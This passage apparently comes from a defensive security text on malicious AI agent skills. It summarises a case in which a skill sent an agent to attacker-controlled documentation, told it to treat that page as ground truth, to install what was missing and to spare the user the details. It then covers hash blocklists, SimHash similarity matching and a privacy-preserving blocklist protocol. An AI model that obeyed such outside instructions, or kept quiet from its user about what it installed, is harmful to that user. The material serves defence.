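In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) found no harmful line in the skill file. The file told the agent to treat the linked documentation as "the ground truth", install anything missing, and avoid bothering the user with technical details. A careful author might write the same instructions for a new tool that changes often. The only thing wrong was the documentation's address, which contained Stitch's name but didn't belong to Google.

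The skill's hash was the same before and after step 5, so pinning it would not have raised an alarm. A pin would have flagged the skills.sh clones, because the attacker changed their files. Scanning the skill again wouldn't have helped unless the scanner also followed the link. Adding the script's hash to the blocklist would have had limited value, because AIR could have changed the script as easily as the page. And if the agent passes a downloaded script straight to an interpreter, there may be no file on the disk to check.

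Once someone knows about such a skill, the hash of its SKILL.md becomes useful. The attacker's method works without changing that file, so installed copies keep the same hash and one blocklist entry can match them all. Hoppe found the file still available on GitHub in September, three months after AIR published its results. Blocking the website as well would cover edited copies that still use the same address.

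To prevent the problem, a reviewer can save the outside instructions in the skill's folder and change the link to point to the saved copy. The manifest hash then covers the instructions, and any change to them needs a new review. The saved copy will go out of date, which is a drawback for software that changes every week. Saving copies may also be a lot of work. AIR says it has found more than 17,800 public add-ons for AI systems that rely on untrusted outside instructions, though this is another figure from a company that sells protection against them.

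### Similarity hashing

Unlike SHA-256, a similarity hash (or fuzzy hash) gives similar files similar values, so a list of similarity hashes can catch some variants that nobody has seen before.

SimHash, a common method for text, works roughly like this:

1. Divide the text into short overlapping pieces, such as every run of three words.
2. Compute an ordinary hash of each piece.
3. For each bit position, count whether more of these hashes have a 1 or a 0 there, and use the more common value in the result.

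Changing one word affects only three of the pieces, so in a long text most of the counts keep the same majority. Software compares two results by counting the positions where they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. The files match if that distance is no greater than a chosen threshold.

Here is an invented example with 16-bit values. Real ones are longer.

| File | Similarity hash | Distance from the listed file |
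|---|---|---|
| The listed malware | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | 0 |
| A variant with a new server address | 1011 0110 1110 0101 | 1 |
| A variant with several new functions | 1011 0110 1010 0111 | 3 |
| A harmless program that shares a library with the malware | 1001 0010 1111 0001 | 3 |
| An unrelated program | 0110 0111 0100 1101 | 8 |

With a threshold of 2, the list catches the first variant and misses the second. Raising the threshold to 3 catches both but also blocks the harmless program. No threshold can catch the second variant without blocking that program, because both are at the same distance.

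Fuzzy hashing can work well for programs. The GoldMax malware, for instance, reached VirusTotal in September 2020 and reappeared in June 2021 with a new SHA-256 hash, but a fuzzy hash still matched the two versions.

Skills are harder because an attacker can copy a legitimate one and add a single harmful line. Fourteen of the malicious skills in VirusTotal's study had usable documentation followed by one comment that connected the agent to an outside server. If the attacker copied the documentation from a real skill, the nearest match to the malicious version would be the original. A similarity entry would block both, while a SHA-256 entry would block only the malicious one. A similarity match is therefore better used to flag a skill for review than to block it automatically.

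### The Half-Moon Cookie protocol

An exact hash list is easy to copy to every machine, but a company may want to keep a similarity list secret, because attackers who had it could adjust their files until none matched. Checking files on the company's server keeps the list private, but customers have to reveal something about their files. *Half-Moon Cookie* (Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter, 2026) proposes a way to keep both the list and the information about customers' files private.

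Their main example is an email attachment:

1. The sender's computer and the server compute the attachment's similarity hash together. They use a garbled circuit, a cryptographic method that lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. This also stops a dishonest sender from submitting the hash of some other, harmless file.
2. They use another private method to check whether the hash is close to anything on the blocklist. The server doesn't learn what the file is, and the sender doesn't learn what is on the list.
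3. If nothing is close enough, the server adds a token for the file to an allowlist.
4. Before opening the attachment, the recipient's computer calculates the similarity hash itself and privately asks the server whether the token is still valid.

The last step takes much less computation because it needs no garbled circuit. The recipient wants to know whether the file is safe and so has no reason to cheat. The sender can therefore do the heavy computation once for many recipients.

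With tokens, the server can withdraw its approval at any time before the file is opened. If it instead signed the file after step 2, recipients could check the signature without contacting the server, but the signature would still be valid if someone discovered an hour later that the file was malicious.

The first step uses the most resources because programs are large. A simpler design would put the whole file through one garbled circuit. For an average email attachment of 194 kilobytes, Zhang and colleagues calculate that this would take 231 times as long as their method of computing the similarity hash and send 43,505 times as much data. These figures compare two private methods. Computing an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same attachment takes about a fifth of a millisecond at one gigabyte a second, and the machine can look up the result in its own copy of the list.

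Privacy doesn't remove the false matches. Two worst-case rates describe the protocol's accuracy. The true-reject rate is the lowest chance of blocking any file that belongs on the blocklist, and the false-reject rate is the highest chance of blocking any file that doesn't. With full SHA-256 hashes, the false-reject rate is practically zero. A similarity list can catch variants, but only with a much higher false-reject rate. If it wrongly blocked one harmless skill in 1,000, it would block about 85 harmless skills in a registry the size of ClawHub, where Yang and colleagues collected 85,130 skills.
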